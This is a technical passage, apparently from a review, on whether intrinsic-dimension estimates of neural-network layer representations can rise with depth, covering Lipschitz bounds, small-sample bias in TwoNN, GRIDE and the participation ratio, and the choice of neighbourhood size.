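Continuity alone does not stop a map from raising dimension. The Hilbert curve is a continuous line that passes through every point of a square, so it turns a set of dimension 1 into a set of dimension 2. Under this map, the new distance between two points is at most a constant times the square root of the old distance, but not always at most a constant times the old distance itself. Schulte and Rügamer prove a general version of the result that covers such maps, and it allows this one to at most double the dimension.

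Most parts of a neural network meet the stricter condition. Schulte and Rügamer collect existing proofs for linear and convolutional layers, common activation functions, pooling, softmax, residual additions and the usual normalization layers. A composition of Lipschitz maps is also Lipschitz, with a constant at most the product of the separate constants. The theorem therefore applies at each layer, so the pointwise dimension can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next.

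Standard self-attention, the operation that lets a transformer's tokens exchange information, is an exception. Its weights depend on products of the inputs, so its sensitivity grows with their size and no single L covers all possible inputs. It is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, and Schulte and Rügamer restrict the theorem to such sets where necessary. This restriction matters little, since real inputs are bounded and the proof only uses a tiny ball around one point. They also list discontinuous operations, such as the top-k gating that sends a token to a few of many subnetworks. The argument still works at every point that does not lie exactly on a discontinuity.

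The choice of token creates a larger gap. The theorem compares a layer's complete output with its complete input, but studies of language models usually keep only the last token's representation, which each layer computes from the previous representations of all the tokens. Suppose a text has two tokens, each represented by one freely varying number. The last token's cloud starts with dimension 1 and rises to dimension 2 if attention copies the first token's number into a second coordinate of the last token, although the two tokens together had dimension 2 from the start.

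Vision transformers are a real example. Schulte and Rügamer measure their CLS token, a summary token that starts as the same vector for every image. Its values across images therefore start as a single point, with dimension zero, and the dimension has to rise once the first layer mixes in information from the image. The theorem still limits a single token's dimension to that of the full input, but it allows the token's dimension to rise between layers. The theorem applies directly to convolutional networks, where researchers measure the activations of the whole layer.

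The data need not lie on one connected surface. Schulte and Rügamer point to evidence that image collections form a union of separate surfaces, roughly one per class, which may have different dimensions. A small enough ball around a point touches only that point's surface, so the proof works for each surface separately. They also prove a matching result for the Hausdorff dimension, a standard definition that assigns one number to the whole set. The Hausdorff dimension of a union is the largest dimension among its parts. If three classes have dimensions 8, 12 and 20, the union has dimension 20, and no Lipschitz layer can raise it.

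They then estimated the dimension separately for each of seven ImageNet categories in ResNet-34 and other convolutional networks. The estimates still rose in the early layers, so mixing classes of different dimension does not explain the rise.

### Why the exact dimension of language-model representations is zero

Schulte and Rügamer have a second, more drastic result for language models. A model has a finite vocabulary and every prompt has a finite length, so the set of possible prompts is countable, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A deterministic model produces one representation for each prompt and position, so the set of representations in any layer is also countable.

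The pointwise dimension of such a set is zero. Any prompt that can occur has some probability c above zero, so a ball of radius r around its representation contains at least c of the distribution, however small r is. As r shrinks, log c stays fixed while log r goes to minus infinity, so log c / log r goes to zero.

This argument holds for the last token as well as for all tokens together, so it applies whichever choice a study makes. If the exact dimension is zero in every layer, neither the rise nor the fall towards the output can be a change in pointwise dimension. In image networks, by contrast, the theorem allows the dimension to fall.

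No experiment can get near this limit. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 tokens. If all were equally likely and each had its own representation, log m(r) / log r would drop below 1 only at radii under 10⁻⁹⁴. A sample of 10,000 sequences contains no information about distances that small.

Digital images are also finite in number. An ImageNet picture at the usual input size consists of 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the lemma should not apply to images because light varies smoothly and the steps between pixel levels come from how images are stored, whereas there is nothing halfway between two words. This is a sensible way to model images, but it ignores the steps because they are too fine to matter, which is a judgement about scale. Researchers who use GRIDE make the same kind of judgement when they ignore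 the smallest distances.

### What the theorem leaves open

The constant L drops out of the proof only as the radius goes to zero. Suppose a two-dimensional cloud, with m₀(ρ) = ρ², enters a layer with L = 1,000. At an output radius of 0.001, the input radius is 10⁻⁶, and the inequality guarantees only that log m₁ / log r is at most 12/3 = 4. At an output radius of 10⁻²⁷, the bound falls to 60/27, or about 2.2. So the layer can make the cloud look more than two-dimensional at distances a sample can resolve, even though it cannot raise the true dimension above two. Deep networks can easily reach large constants because the layers' constants multiply. Thirty-two layers with a constant of 3 each give a bound of about 2 × 10¹⁵ for the whole network.

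The theorem shows that a higher estimate does not mean a higher pointwise dimension, but it does not show that the curve is noise. Schulte and Rügamer regard the consistent pattern across networks as a sign of some real geometric property, though they conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the underlying dimension. That conclusion is fair for the early layers of a convolutional network, where the estimate rises even though the true dimension cannot, but it is too strong for the later layers, where both may fall.

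Many users of these estimators were not trying to measure the dimension in the limit. Facco and colleagues, who wanted TwoNN to count the soft directions, called the strict limit "clearly irrelevant for practical purposes", and GRIDE's developers designed it to give the dimension as an explicit function of scale. In *Accurate Estimation of the Intrinsic Dimension Using Graph Distances*, Granata and Carnevale (2016) also tie the "true" dimension to the spatial resolution that matters. They scattered 10,000 points over a unit square and added noise across a thickness of 0.01. On a logarithmic plot of the number of point pairs within a given distance, the slope was 3 at short distances and 2 at longer ones, and both values correctly describe the thin slab. Ansuini and colleagues also stated that the dimension of real data "always depends on the scale of distances".

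On this view, a rising curve means that more directions matter at the distances between neighbours, which the theorem does not rule out. Schulte and Rügamer propose that any acceptable estimator should give a curve that never rises across Lipschitz layers. This requirement makes sense for an estimator of pointwise dimension in a convolutional network, but it would be wrong for an estimator of dimension at a chosen scale, which should rise when a layer makes more directions matter at that scale.

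The scale-based view also needs evidence. Facco and colleagues call a dimension well defined only if the estimate stays roughly constant over a range of scales. On their noisy plane, they found such a plateau at 2 with samples of around 1,000 points, but with larger samples the noise affected the estimate. Without a plateau, the estimate depends on where the neighbours happen to lie. Using the same neighbour rank in every layer does not fix the scale, because the 32nd neighbour may be closer than the data's width in a given direction in one layer and much farther away than that width in the next.

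### How stretching changes the estimate

Suppose 1,000 points are scattered at random through a box measuring 1 × 1 × 10,000. There is one point every 10 units along the long side on average, so a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 5 units away. Nearly all of that distance runs along the box, because two points can differ by at most 1 along each short side. Positions along the short sides therefore hardly affect the distances, and TwoNN gives a dimension only slightly above 1.

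Now suppose a layer divides the long coordinate by 10,000 and leaves the other two alone, so that the same 1,000 points fill a cube with sides of 1. Nearest neighbours are about 0.055 apart and differ in all three directions, so the estimate is close to 3. But the points were already spread over a three-dimensional solid before the layer. The layer is linear, and multiplying the coordinate by 10,000 inverts it. Since the layer and its inverse are both Lipschitz, the theorem applies in both directions and the pointwise dimension must be the same before and after.

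The layer in this example has L = 1 and moves no two points farther apart, so the estimate can rise without any expansion. It rises because one direction stops dominating the distances. Reversing the layer would make the estimate fall, so a network could produce the whole hump by first shrinking its longest directions and later stretching a few of them. More data would eventually reveal the effect, but filling the original box as densely as 1,000 points fill the cube would take about 10 million points.

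Stretching also changes linear measures. The participation ratio is almost exactly 1 for the box and 3 for the cube. This would explain why spectral entropy follows the estimated dimension in so many networks.

### Brightness, contrast and a synthetic hierarchy

Ansuini and colleagues added a long direction of this kind to real data by shifting the brightness of each MNIST image by a random number between 0 and 100. The shift moves an image along a single straight line in pixel space. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so two images whose shifts differ by 50 are 50 × √784 = 1,400 units apart along that line. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the unshifted images are typically about 10 units apart.

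The box also suggests why the shift lowered the input estimate from about 13 to about 3 rather than to 1. The 1,800 images are spread over 2,800 units, so the average gap along the brightness line is about 1.6 units. Each image has roughly a dozen others within 10 units, and the shapes of the digits still affect which of those are its nearest neighbours.

The rise in the early layers appeared only after the brightness shift, so one dominant direction in the input can be enough to create it. But the experiment used a small network and an artificial disturbance, so it cannot show that large image classifiers have a hump for the same reason. Ansuini and colleagues suggest that they do, because differences in brightness and contrast dominate ordinary photographs and the early layers remove them in "a sort of whitening". Whitening rescales the data so that variance is more equal across directions.

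Evidence from ordinary photographs supports the first half of that account. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* estimates the dimension of ImageNet pictures before and after contrast normalization, which subtracts each image's average pixel value and divides by the image's standard deviation. This step removes two numbers per image, so it cannot add dimensions. Yet for pictures of koalas, one of the categories that Ansuini and colleagues used, the estimate rose from 45.0 to 70.0.

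The estimator in that comparison matches the distances and angles between neighbours to those in simulated point clouds of known dimension. The figures of 45.0 and 70.0 come from a version that leaves out the average angle. When the average angle is also matched, the estimate rises more, from 24.9 to 72.2. But differences in contrast distort that angle, so the smaller rise is more reliable. Contrast and brightness evidently lower the estimated dimension of raw photographs. It is still unknown how much of the rise inside an ImageNet classifier comes from removing them.

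Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, reached the same explanation independently of Schulte and Rügamer's theorem. In an appendix, they call a rise in dimension with depth "impossible for continuous smooth manifolds" and describe a cloud of points with one coordinate multiplied by a large factor. The cloud appears one-dimensional, so a network that undoes the stretching raises the measured dimension without changing the actual one.

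Their own data came from the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial classification tasks. A class label generates a short string of high-level features, each of which generates a string of lower-level features, and so on down to the input. Several strings can stand for the same feature, like synonyms. The squared distance between two inputs is twice the number of positions in which they differ, so all positions count equally.

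Cagnetta and colleagues trained a convolutional network on one such task and estimated the dimension from how the average nearest-neighbour distance shrinks as the sample grows. In d dimensions, that distance is proportional to P^(−1/d) for P points, so a hundredfold increase in P makes neighbours ten times closer in two dimensions but only about 1.26 times closer in twenty. The estimate fell steadily from the input to the output. They attribute the lack of an initial rise to the absence of spurious or noisy directions in the data.

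The result fits the stretching account but tests it only weakly, because Cagnetta and colleagues did not add a long direction to their inputs to see whether a rise would appear, and they used a different estimator from the studies that found the hump. The brightness experiment makes that comparison, but on other data. The inputs of the Random Hierarchy Model are also a finite set, whose true dimension is zero, so the steady fall is itself a change in dimension at a finite scale.

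### Neighbour distances, width, angle and length

Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause of the rise in the representations themselves, starting with the neighbour distances used in the estimates. In Llama, Mistral and Pythia, the distances to near and far neighbours all grew with depth. In the early layers, the distances to the 1st and 2nd neighbours grew by about as much as those to the 32nd and 64th, which pushed the ratios towards 1. In later layers, the distances to the farther neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimates declined.

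*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) gives the expected ratio of second to first neighbour distance as d/(d − 1), which approaches 1 as the dimension grows. Adding the same amount to both distances therefore raises the estimated dimension, because it brings their ratio closer to 1, while multiplying both by the same factor leaves the estimate unchanged. The table shows the dimension TwoNN would estimate if every point had the two distances given.

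| Change to the distances | r₁ | r₂ | Ratio | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 11 | 1.100 | 10.5 |
| Both doubled | 20 | 22 | 1.100 | 10.5 |
| 10 added to both | 20 | 21 | 1.050 | 20.5 |
| 300 added to both squared distances | 20 | 20.5 | 1.026 | 39 |

The estimators are functions of these distance ratios, so the distance curves explain the estimates arithmetically. They do not identify a cause, because a cloud with a truly higher dimension would also have ratios closer to 1. The way the distances grow needs a separate explanation.

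Schulte and Rügamer rule out layer width as the cause of the rise and fall in the three language models, because the width of these models is constant. Width was an obvious candidate because points tend to become equally far apart in spaces with many independent directions. In the convolutional networks, the width and the estimated dimension follow different curves. Schulte and Rügamer also placed 5,000 points with a true dimension of 50 in spaces of various widths. The TwoNN and MLE estimates hardly changed, as expected, because adding empty coordinates doesn't change the distances between points. Ansuini and colleagues had already observed that the estimate in VGG-16 kept rising after the layer width had begun to shrink.

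The angles between representations seem no better at explaining the rising estimates. Schulte and Rügamer measured the cosine similarity between the last-token representations of different prompts, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia, and it changed little across the layers, apart from the last. Yet the dimension estimate rose in all three models. Average cosine is a crude measure here because it depends on where the origin lies. Adding the same vector to every representation could raise it without changing the distances between points.

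The remaining candidate was the length of the representations, meaning their distance from the origin. In the language models, length grew with depth and closely followed the neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer think this growth very likely drives the distances, and through them the estimates. They suggest that a model has to add each prompt's context to the last token to predict the next one, which moves different prompts into different regions of the space.

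Uniform growth in length cannot explain the rise. Doubling every representation doubles every distance, and the estimate stays at 10.5, as in the second row of the table. The cosines are also stable. Two vectors of equal length ℓ and cosine c are √(2(1 − c)) × ℓ apart, so if c stays the same while ℓ grows, their distance grows in proportion to ℓ. The average lengths and angles therefore describe something close to uniform scaling, which would leave the estimate unchanged.

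A second objection is that the estimated dimension can rise without expansion, as the shrinking box suggests and the convolutional networks show. The networks' representations tend to get shorter with depth, which Schulte and Rügamer attribute to the shrinking width of the layers, but the estimated dimension rises in the early layers. Although length still follows the neighbour distances in these networks, both can fall while the estimate rises.

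Only uneven changes can move the estimate. Suppose a layer adds new, independent variation in many directions perpendicular to the existing ones. By Pythagoras' theorem, squared distances along perpendicular directions add up, so with many such directions the total added is nearly the same for every pair of points. In the last row of the table, adding 300 to both squared distances nearly quadruples the estimate. Attention could add such variation to a language model's last token by bringing in context from the rest of the prompt. This growth in the weak directions spreads the variance more evenly, as shrinking the dominant direction does in the box.

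Length alone does not show whether the expansion is uniform, so Schulte and Rügamer use spectral entropy. Its rise in the early layers suggests that the expansion is uneven.

Lengths can also vary from point to point. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation* tests this by multiplying each point in a 70-dimensional Gaussian cloud by its own random factor. Points with small factors lie closer to the others and become neighbours of many of them. With a moderate spread of factors, the estimate from matching both distances and average angles fell from 71.9 to 22.8, while the distance component alone gave 71.2. Dividing out the factors brought the combined estimate back to 71.9.

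The same sensitivity appears at the peak layer of AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. A version of GRIDE that ignores the average angle gave estimates of 115 to 248 there, depending on the network, while a version that matches that angle gave 17 to 37 for the same activations. The study accepts Schulte and Rügamer's theorem and describes the early peak as consistent with ratios near 1 inflating the estimate.

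## How the number of samples changes the estimates

Ansuini and colleagues computed each estimate from 450 images, and Cheng and colleagues used 10,000 snippets of text. Samples of this size are large for data with a few dimensions, but they are so small for data with a hundred that both nearest-neighbour estimators and the participation ratio come out too low. The size of the error depends on the shape of the point cloud as well as its true dimension. Because the shape changes from layer to layer, the error could create a rise and fall across layers, whereas an error that depended only on the true dimension could only flatten one.

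### Why the nearest neighbour is not near

Scatter N points evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. A smaller ball of radius r around the centre takes up r^d of the volume, so it contains N × r^d points on average. That number reaches one at

r = N^(−1/d),

which is the typical distance from the centre to the nearest point.

| Dimension | Distance with 500 points | Distance with 10,000 points | Increase in points needed to halve the distance |
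|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 2^100, or about 10³⁰ times |

In 100 dimensions, twenty times as many points bring the nearest neighbour only 3% closer.

Most points in a 100-dimensional ball are farther from their nearest neighbour than the centre is from its own. Half the ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.7% of its radius, so almost every point sits near the surface. Two such points usually lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centre, about 1.4 radii apart. Even the nearest of 500 points is about 1.2 radii away, which is farther than the centre.

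TwoNN assumes constant density out to the second neighbour. This assumption fails at a distance of 1.2, because a ball of that radius around a point near the surface lies almost entirely outside the cloud. As the ball grows, it takes in fewer new points than it would at constant density, so the second neighbour is too far away. The ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's is then too large, which makes the estimated dimension too low.

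The shortfall grows with the dimension. The squared distance between two points near the surface is about 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, and these cosines vary around zero by about 1/√d. For a fixed number of points, the average log ratio of the first two neighbour distances therefore shrinks like 1/√d, whereas the formula assumes it shrinks like 1/d. The estimate is the inverse of that average, so in very high dimensions it grows only like √d, and quadrupling the true dimension only doubles it.

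The angles between neighbours show whether real representations have this problem. In a small, evenly filled neighbourhood, the directions from a point to two of its neighbours are 90° apart on average, in any dimension. If all points are about equally far apart, any three of them form a nearly equilateral triangle and the angle is about 60°. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* measured the average angle in AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, using 500 images at a time. The typical value was between 45° and 63° in every layer examined, so none of these 500-image samples has the even, local neighbourhoods that the estimators assume.

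### How far the estimates fall short

Schulte and Rügamer measured the error of TwoNN and the MLE on 5,000 points drawn uniformly from a ball of known dimension, repeating this 20 times for each dimension. Both estimates fell further below the true dimension as it grew, and changing the number of neighbours in the MLE did not remove the error.

*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation* gives figures for a similar test on cubes, using 2,500 points and 20 repetitions.

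| True dimension of the cube | TwoNN | MLE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| 17 | 14.2 | 13.2 |
| 24 | 18.8 | 17.2 |
| 70 | 40.2 | 35.7 |

The underestimate is about 10% at dimension 10 and more than 40% at dimension 70. These results support Ansuini and colleagues' advice to treat estimates above about 20 as lower bounds, but they call the underestimate moderate, which is too mild for their highest estimates. Those were the VGG and ResNet peaks of 100 to 120, which came from less than a fifth as many points as the cube test used. The error should be much smaller for Cheng and colleagues' estimates for language models, which were on the order of ten and came from 10,000 points.

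### Whether the error can create a peak

Both estimators rank the four cubes correctly by dimension. If the point clouds in a network's layers also differed only in dimension, the measured hump would be a flattened version of a real one.

The estimates can rank clouds in the wrong order when the clouds also differ in shape or density. In the same set of tests, TwoNN gave 9.4 for a sphere, 9.1 for the cube and 6.4 for a cloud with uneven density, all of dimension 10. It gave 7.3 for a curved cloud of dimension 9, which is higher than its estimate for the uneven cloud. It also gave 13.3 for another curved cloud, of dimension 12, and only 14.2 for the cube of dimension 17. If the density of a network's representations changed from layer to layer, the estimate could therefore rise or fall even at a constant dimension.

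Variation in the lengths of the representations can also raise estimates. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation*, an estimate from neighbour distances, already corrected for sample size, rose from 65 to 84 as the lengths in a 70-dimensional Gaussian cloud became more uneven. Noise raises estimates too. In the same study, adding noise equal to 40% of the typical distance to the tenth neighbour raised two corrected distance estimates by 11% and 13% of the true dimension.

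The effects of uneven density and uneven lengths are small compared with the hump. For the same ImageNet categories, the TwoNN estimate more than triples, from about 30 for the raw pictures to 100 to 120 at the peak in VGG and ResNet networks. In the tests, uneven density changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5, and the most uneven lengths changed it by 30%. The average angles at the peak layers of the image networks match the middle of the simulated range, where uneven lengths raised the estimate by at most about 15%. This comparison is rough, because the average angle also depends on the dimension and the number of points. Stretching is a more likely cause of a large rise, because when a few directions are long, an estimate from a finite sample can leave out any number of short ones.

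Schulte and Rügamer argue that a lower bound is useful for comparing layers only if its error is consistent across them, and that here the error cannot be consistent. They rely on the theorem that a layer cannot raise the pointwise dimension, so when the estimate rises from one layer to the next, the error must have changed. The ball test alone does not establish this, because all balls have the same shape.

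If the estimate of 100 at the peak is a lower bound, the images themselves must also have a pointwise dimension of at least 100, because the theorem shows that the network cannot add dimensions. The TwoNN estimate for the images is less than a third of that. On this reading, the early part of the curve rises because the underestimate gets smaller.

Other evidence suggests that nearest-neighbour methods can miss most of the dimensions of images. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation* cites estimates of 66 to 152 for single MNIST digits from diffusion models, which are trained to generate images by removing noise. The MLE gives 13 to 14. Nobody knows the true dimension of these images, and the diffusion estimates may also be wrong. Nearest-neighbour estimates are not always lower bounds either, since the estimate for a cloud of dimension 12 was 13.3.

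### The subsampling test

A standard check is to discard data and see whether the estimate changes. With fewer points, neighbours are farther apart, so a stable estimate suggests that the dimension is well defined over a range of distances. Ansuini and colleagues ran this test on 1,440 computer-generated pictures of 40 objects, each shown from 36 views. They took a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned its last layers on 1,200 of the pictures. The estimated dimension rose at the first pooling layer and then fell steadily, reaching about 19 at the fourth.

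They shuffled the 1,440 pictures and split them into equal parts, varying the number of parts from one to 20, so that the smallest parts had 72 pictures each. They estimated the dimension of every part and averaged the results for each size. The estimates were stable over a wide range of sizes, which they took as evidence that they had enough pictures.

However, they report the test only for the fifth pooling layer, the two hidden layers after it and the output. The estimates for all of these layers were already below 19, in the range where TwoNN works well. The test therefore supports the low estimates in these layers but provides no evidence about the peak.

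Extending the test to the peak in intrinsic dimension would add little. Using a twentieth of the points puts the nearest neighbour about 35% farther away in ten dimensions, which gives the test a useful range of distances, but only 3% farther away in 100 dimensions. An estimate could look stable over that narrow range and still be far from the true dimension.

Collecting more images would not help much either. The collection that Ansuini and colleagues released has between 547 and 947 single-object pictures for each of the seven ImageNet categories. In 100 dimensions, doubling a sample of 500 would bring neighbours less than 1% closer.

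### Calibrating against simulated clouds

Since more data cannot remove the error, another approach is to reproduce it in simulations. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation* does this with an estimator called Gride–Profiled. The estimator compares the real cloud with simulated balls of every candidate dimension from 1 to 400, each with about as many points as the real cloud, and selects the dimension whose neighbour statistics match best. If a small sample distorts the real and simulated clouds in the same way, the distortion cancels.

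The principle is easiest to follow with TwoNN. If the uncorrected estimate is a for the real cloud and b for a simulated one, the mismatch between their distance ratios is

ln(a/b) + b/a − 1.

The mismatch between two estimates a and b is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose the estimate is 40 for the real cloud, 19 for a simulated cloud of dimension 24, and 40 for a simulated cloud of dimension 70. The mismatch with the real cloud is about 0.22 for the first simulated cloud and zero for the second, so the corrected estimate is 70.

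Gride–Profiled applies a longer formula of the same kind to the ratio of the tenth to the fifth neighbour distance. It also measures how tightly the angles between neighbours cluster around their average, which they do more tightly in higher dimensions. For each candidate dimension, the estimator adds the distance and angle mismatches, then selects the candidate with the smallest sum. "Profiled" means it ignores the average angle, which uneven lengths can shift. A second version, Gride–Full, also tries to match the average angle.

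Estimates from Gride–Profiled, a modified version of GRIDE, rose and fell across the layers of all four networks, as did those from TwoNN and the MLE. The study drew three samples of 500 images from each of the seven categories used by Ansuini and colleagues. In AlexNet, the TwoNN estimate rose from 29.7 for the input to 69.1 after the first pooling layer, then fell to 65.3 after the second, 38.6 after the third, and 28.0, 21.7 and 17.2 in the three final layers. These values closely reproduce the AlexNet curve from 2019.

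Gride–Profiled gave intrinsic dimension estimates of 115 at AlexNet's second pooling layer, where the hump peaks, and 22 at the output. These are about 1.8 and 1.3 times the TwoNN values, respectively, so the corrected hump is taller. Correcting an error that flattens the hump should have this effect, although part of the difference may come from using different neighbours and also using angles.

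The large gap between the two versions at the peak nearly disappears by the output. The table compares their typical estimates at the layer where Gride–Profiled peaks and at the output.

| Network | Gride–Profiled, peak layer | Gride–Profiled, output | Gride–Full, same peak layer | Gride–Full, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 115 | 22 | 17 | 22 |
| VGG-16 | 197 | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| ResNet-18 | 248 | 33 | 37 | 29 |
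| ResNet-34 | 245 | 31 | 37 | 24 |

With Gride–Full, the estimate does not fall between these two layers in VGG-16, and it rises in AlexNet. Whether the estimate falls sharply after the peak layer therefore depends on how the estimator treats the average angle.

The low values are suspect. On the 70-dimensional Gaussian cloud with moderately uneven lengths, Gride–Full gave 17 and Gride–Profiled gave 61. A result of 17 at AlexNet's peak layer could therefore come from a cloud of much higher dimension.

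The high values are also uncertain. The average angle in the simulated balls ranged from 64° to 82°, while the typical angle in the networks was below 64° in every layer, so no ball matched the real clouds. Ignoring the average angle does not make the balls and the real clouds alike in other ways. The accuracy tests also used known dimensions of at most 70, far below the peaks of 197 to 248.

The correction does not always improve accuracy on small samples. Across 24 artificial clouds of 625 points each, Gride–Profiled had an average error of 17%, compared with 15% for TwoNN. With 5,000 points per cloud, the error fell to 7% for Gride–Profiled and 11% for TwoNN. Many of these clouds have only a few dimensions, where TwoNN has little error to correct, so the comparison is weaker evidence about how well the correction works at the peaks.

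Ordinary small-sample underestimation is unlikely to create the hump in image classifiers, since correcting for it makes the hump taller. But the correction relies on simulated balls that extend equally in all directions, so it does not account for data stretched more in some directions than others.

### The participation ratio from few samples

Small samples also lower the participation ratio (PR), and a short calculation gives the size of the error. For P representations from a layer, with their mean subtracted, the sum of the covariance eigenvalues equals the average squared length of a representation. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average squared dot product over all pairs, including each representation paired with itself.

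Let T be the sum of the true eigenvalues and S the sum of their squares, so that the true PR is T²/S. Two different representations have an average squared dot product of S. If all representations have a squared length of about T, each one paired with itself contributes T², which is usually much larger. These self-pairs make up a share 1/P of all pairs, so the estimated sum of squares is about S + T²/P. Dividing by T² gives

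1 / estimated PR ≈ 1 / true PR + 1 / P.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives this rule with an additional term, 1/Q, for studies that observe only Q of many units. That term matters for brain recordings, but researchers can read every unit of an artificial network.

With 48 inputs, a true PR of 20 gives an estimate of about 14, and a true PR of 200 gives about 39. A tenfold difference shrinks to less than threefold, but the order stays the same. As with the cubes, the error flattens a hump and cannot create one while the assumptions hold. If lengths vary, the self-pairs contribute more, and by a different amount in each layer, so the order may change. A small sample also limits spectral entropy, as it does PC-ID, by capping the number of nonzero eigenvalues.

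Chun and colleagues correct the error by leaving out the self-pairs. They estimate the denominator by averaging the squared dot products of different inputs, and the numerator from the products of their squared lengths. Subtracting the mean adds terms that combine up to four different inputs. They can leave out repeated units in the same way. The numerator and denominator are then right on average. Their ratio is still slightly biased, but much less than the original estimate. In a simulation with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

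They also tested the correction on a Llama 3 model with 4,096 units per layer. They used 483 sentences in nine languages, represented each sentence by its last token and computed the PR separately for each language. In the last layer, nearly all the improvement came from correcting for the number of sentences. Correcting for the number of units made almost no difference, as expected when every unit is available.

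They then compared the layers using only a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language. The uncorrected PR was far too low but kept the overall shape of the curve. The corrected PR also rose towards the middle layers and fell again, and its curve showed more detail. This is good evidence that the small sample did not create the rise and fall in PR, though it comes from one model and one collection of translated sentences.

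Noise raises PR, which partly offsets the drop caused by having few samples. For example, a cloud with ten eigenvalues of 10 has a PR of 10. Adding noise with a variance of 0.1 in each of 1,000 directions raises the PR to about 39, because the many small eigenvalues together hold almost half the variance. With only 48 inputs, the estimate for the noisy cloud drops to about 21, which matches neither the clean cloud's PR nor the noisy cloud's.

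Chun and colleagues found both errors. They generated a curved cloud of points, added noise, and computed PR from the points within a small radius of each one. The noise made the TwoNN estimate far too high. The uncorrected local PR was too low at small radii because few points fell within them. Their corrected version approached the true dimension as the radius shrank.

Recording every input twice and multiplying responses from different recordings averages out independent noise. This works for brain recordings, but a network without random operations produces the same activations each time. Any fine variation in its representations is part of the point cloud, and repeating the input cannot separate it from the larger structure.

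## How the neighbourhood size changes the profile

Using more distant neighbours to estimate intrinsic dimension can separate the fine variation in a network's representations from larger structure. But the estimate then depends on the neighbourhood size, which researchers have to choose before they can plot dimension across layers. If the rise and fall appeared with 32 neighbours and vanished with 64, it would be an artifact of that choice.

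### Noise nearby, edges and curvature farther out

The two neighbour ranks that GRIDE compares affect how quickly the effect of noise fades with distance. Denti and colleagues tested this on 50,000 points from a flat two-dimensional Gaussian, with slight noise added in three dimensions. The estimate fell to 2.1 at an average neighbour distance of 0.08 when one rank was twice the other, but only at 0.18 when one was 50 times the other. This is one reason to compare the k-th neighbour with the 2k-th.

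*Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) points out that a larger neighbourhood requires a stronger assumption of constant density. That assumption fails at the edge of a cloud of points, as Doimo shows with 32,000 points scattered evenly through cubes of known dimension. In two dimensions, GRIDE gave 1.97 with the 1st and 2nd neighbours and 1.98 with the 16th and 32nd. In 50 dimensions, it gave 34 and 30 with the same pairs. Most points in a high-dimensional cube lie near its boundary, and a larger neighbourhood extends farther into the empty space outside. Larger neighbourhoods therefore lower high estimates more than low ones, which would flatten a hump in the profile.

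Curvature can instead raise the estimate as neighbourhoods grow. On a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet, the estimate rises above 2 once neighbourhoods reach the next turn of the roll. For 698 pictures of a face, Doimo's estimate rose from about 3.5 to about 4 as the neighbourhoods grew, which would fit a curved cloud of points.

GRIDE's error bars don't reflect these problems. With 2,000 or 20,000 points, a larger k narrows the confidence interval even as the assumption of constant density becomes less accurate. In one of Doimo's two-dimensional tests, the estimate at k = 256 was 1.930 ± 0.001, an interval that excludes the true value of 2.

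A large change in k can also have little effect on the neighbourhood's radius. In a hundred dimensions, doubling k increases the radius by only 0.7%.

### Choosing k from a plateau

The usual compromise is to plot the estimate against the neighbourhood size k and look for a plateau. Noise should distort the estimate at values of k below the plateau, and edges, curvature and uneven density should distort it at values above.

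Cheng and colleagues used this method for their five language models. For each model and corpus, they computed GRIDE at successive powers of two in a few representative layers, then picked a plateau by eye. For Pythia on the Pile, every layer they plotted was roughly flat around k = 32, so they chose that value. They kept one k for all layers of a given model and corpus. On ordinary text the chosen values ran from 16 to 128, with 32 in about half the cases. (They chose k again for shuffled text, where it ranged from 8 to 256.)

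They then halved and doubled each k. The curves kept their shape in all five models, and the estimates themselves changed very little.

At k = 32, this check compares the 16th neighbour with the 32nd, the 32nd with the 64th and the 64th with the 128th, which covers three separate shells around each point. Under GRIDE's assumptions, the distance ratios in separate shells are independent, so the formula does not force them to agree. The check is therefore good evidence that the hump does not depend on one value of k.

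The check is weaker evidence that the hump is stable across distances, because in ten dimensions, roughly the level of these estimates, the 128th neighbour is only about 23% farther away than the 16th. Cheng and colleagues had also picked each k because the estimate was flat there, so some stability was built in. The check would also miss any distortion that affects all three shells alike. Such a distortion could come from a few very long directions in the cloud or from representing each text by its last token.

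The check also covers only the shape of each curve, not its height relative to other curves. On the Pile, for example, Cheng and colleagues used k = 128 for Mistral and k = 32 for OLMo, so part of any difference in height between those two curves could come from the different k values.

### Speech models and a change of k between layers

In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) repeated the procedure on six language models and three speech models to find out whether the layers with the highest estimated dimension also best predict human brain activity. They used 10,000 random 20-word contexts from the Pile for the language models and 10,000 audiobook clips of up to 20 seconds for the speech models. They report the layer where the estimate peaks at the chosen k, half that value and twice that value.

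| Model | Layers | Chosen k | Peak at k/2 | Peak at k | Peak at 2k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 12 | 64 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| OPT-1.3b | 24 | 32 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
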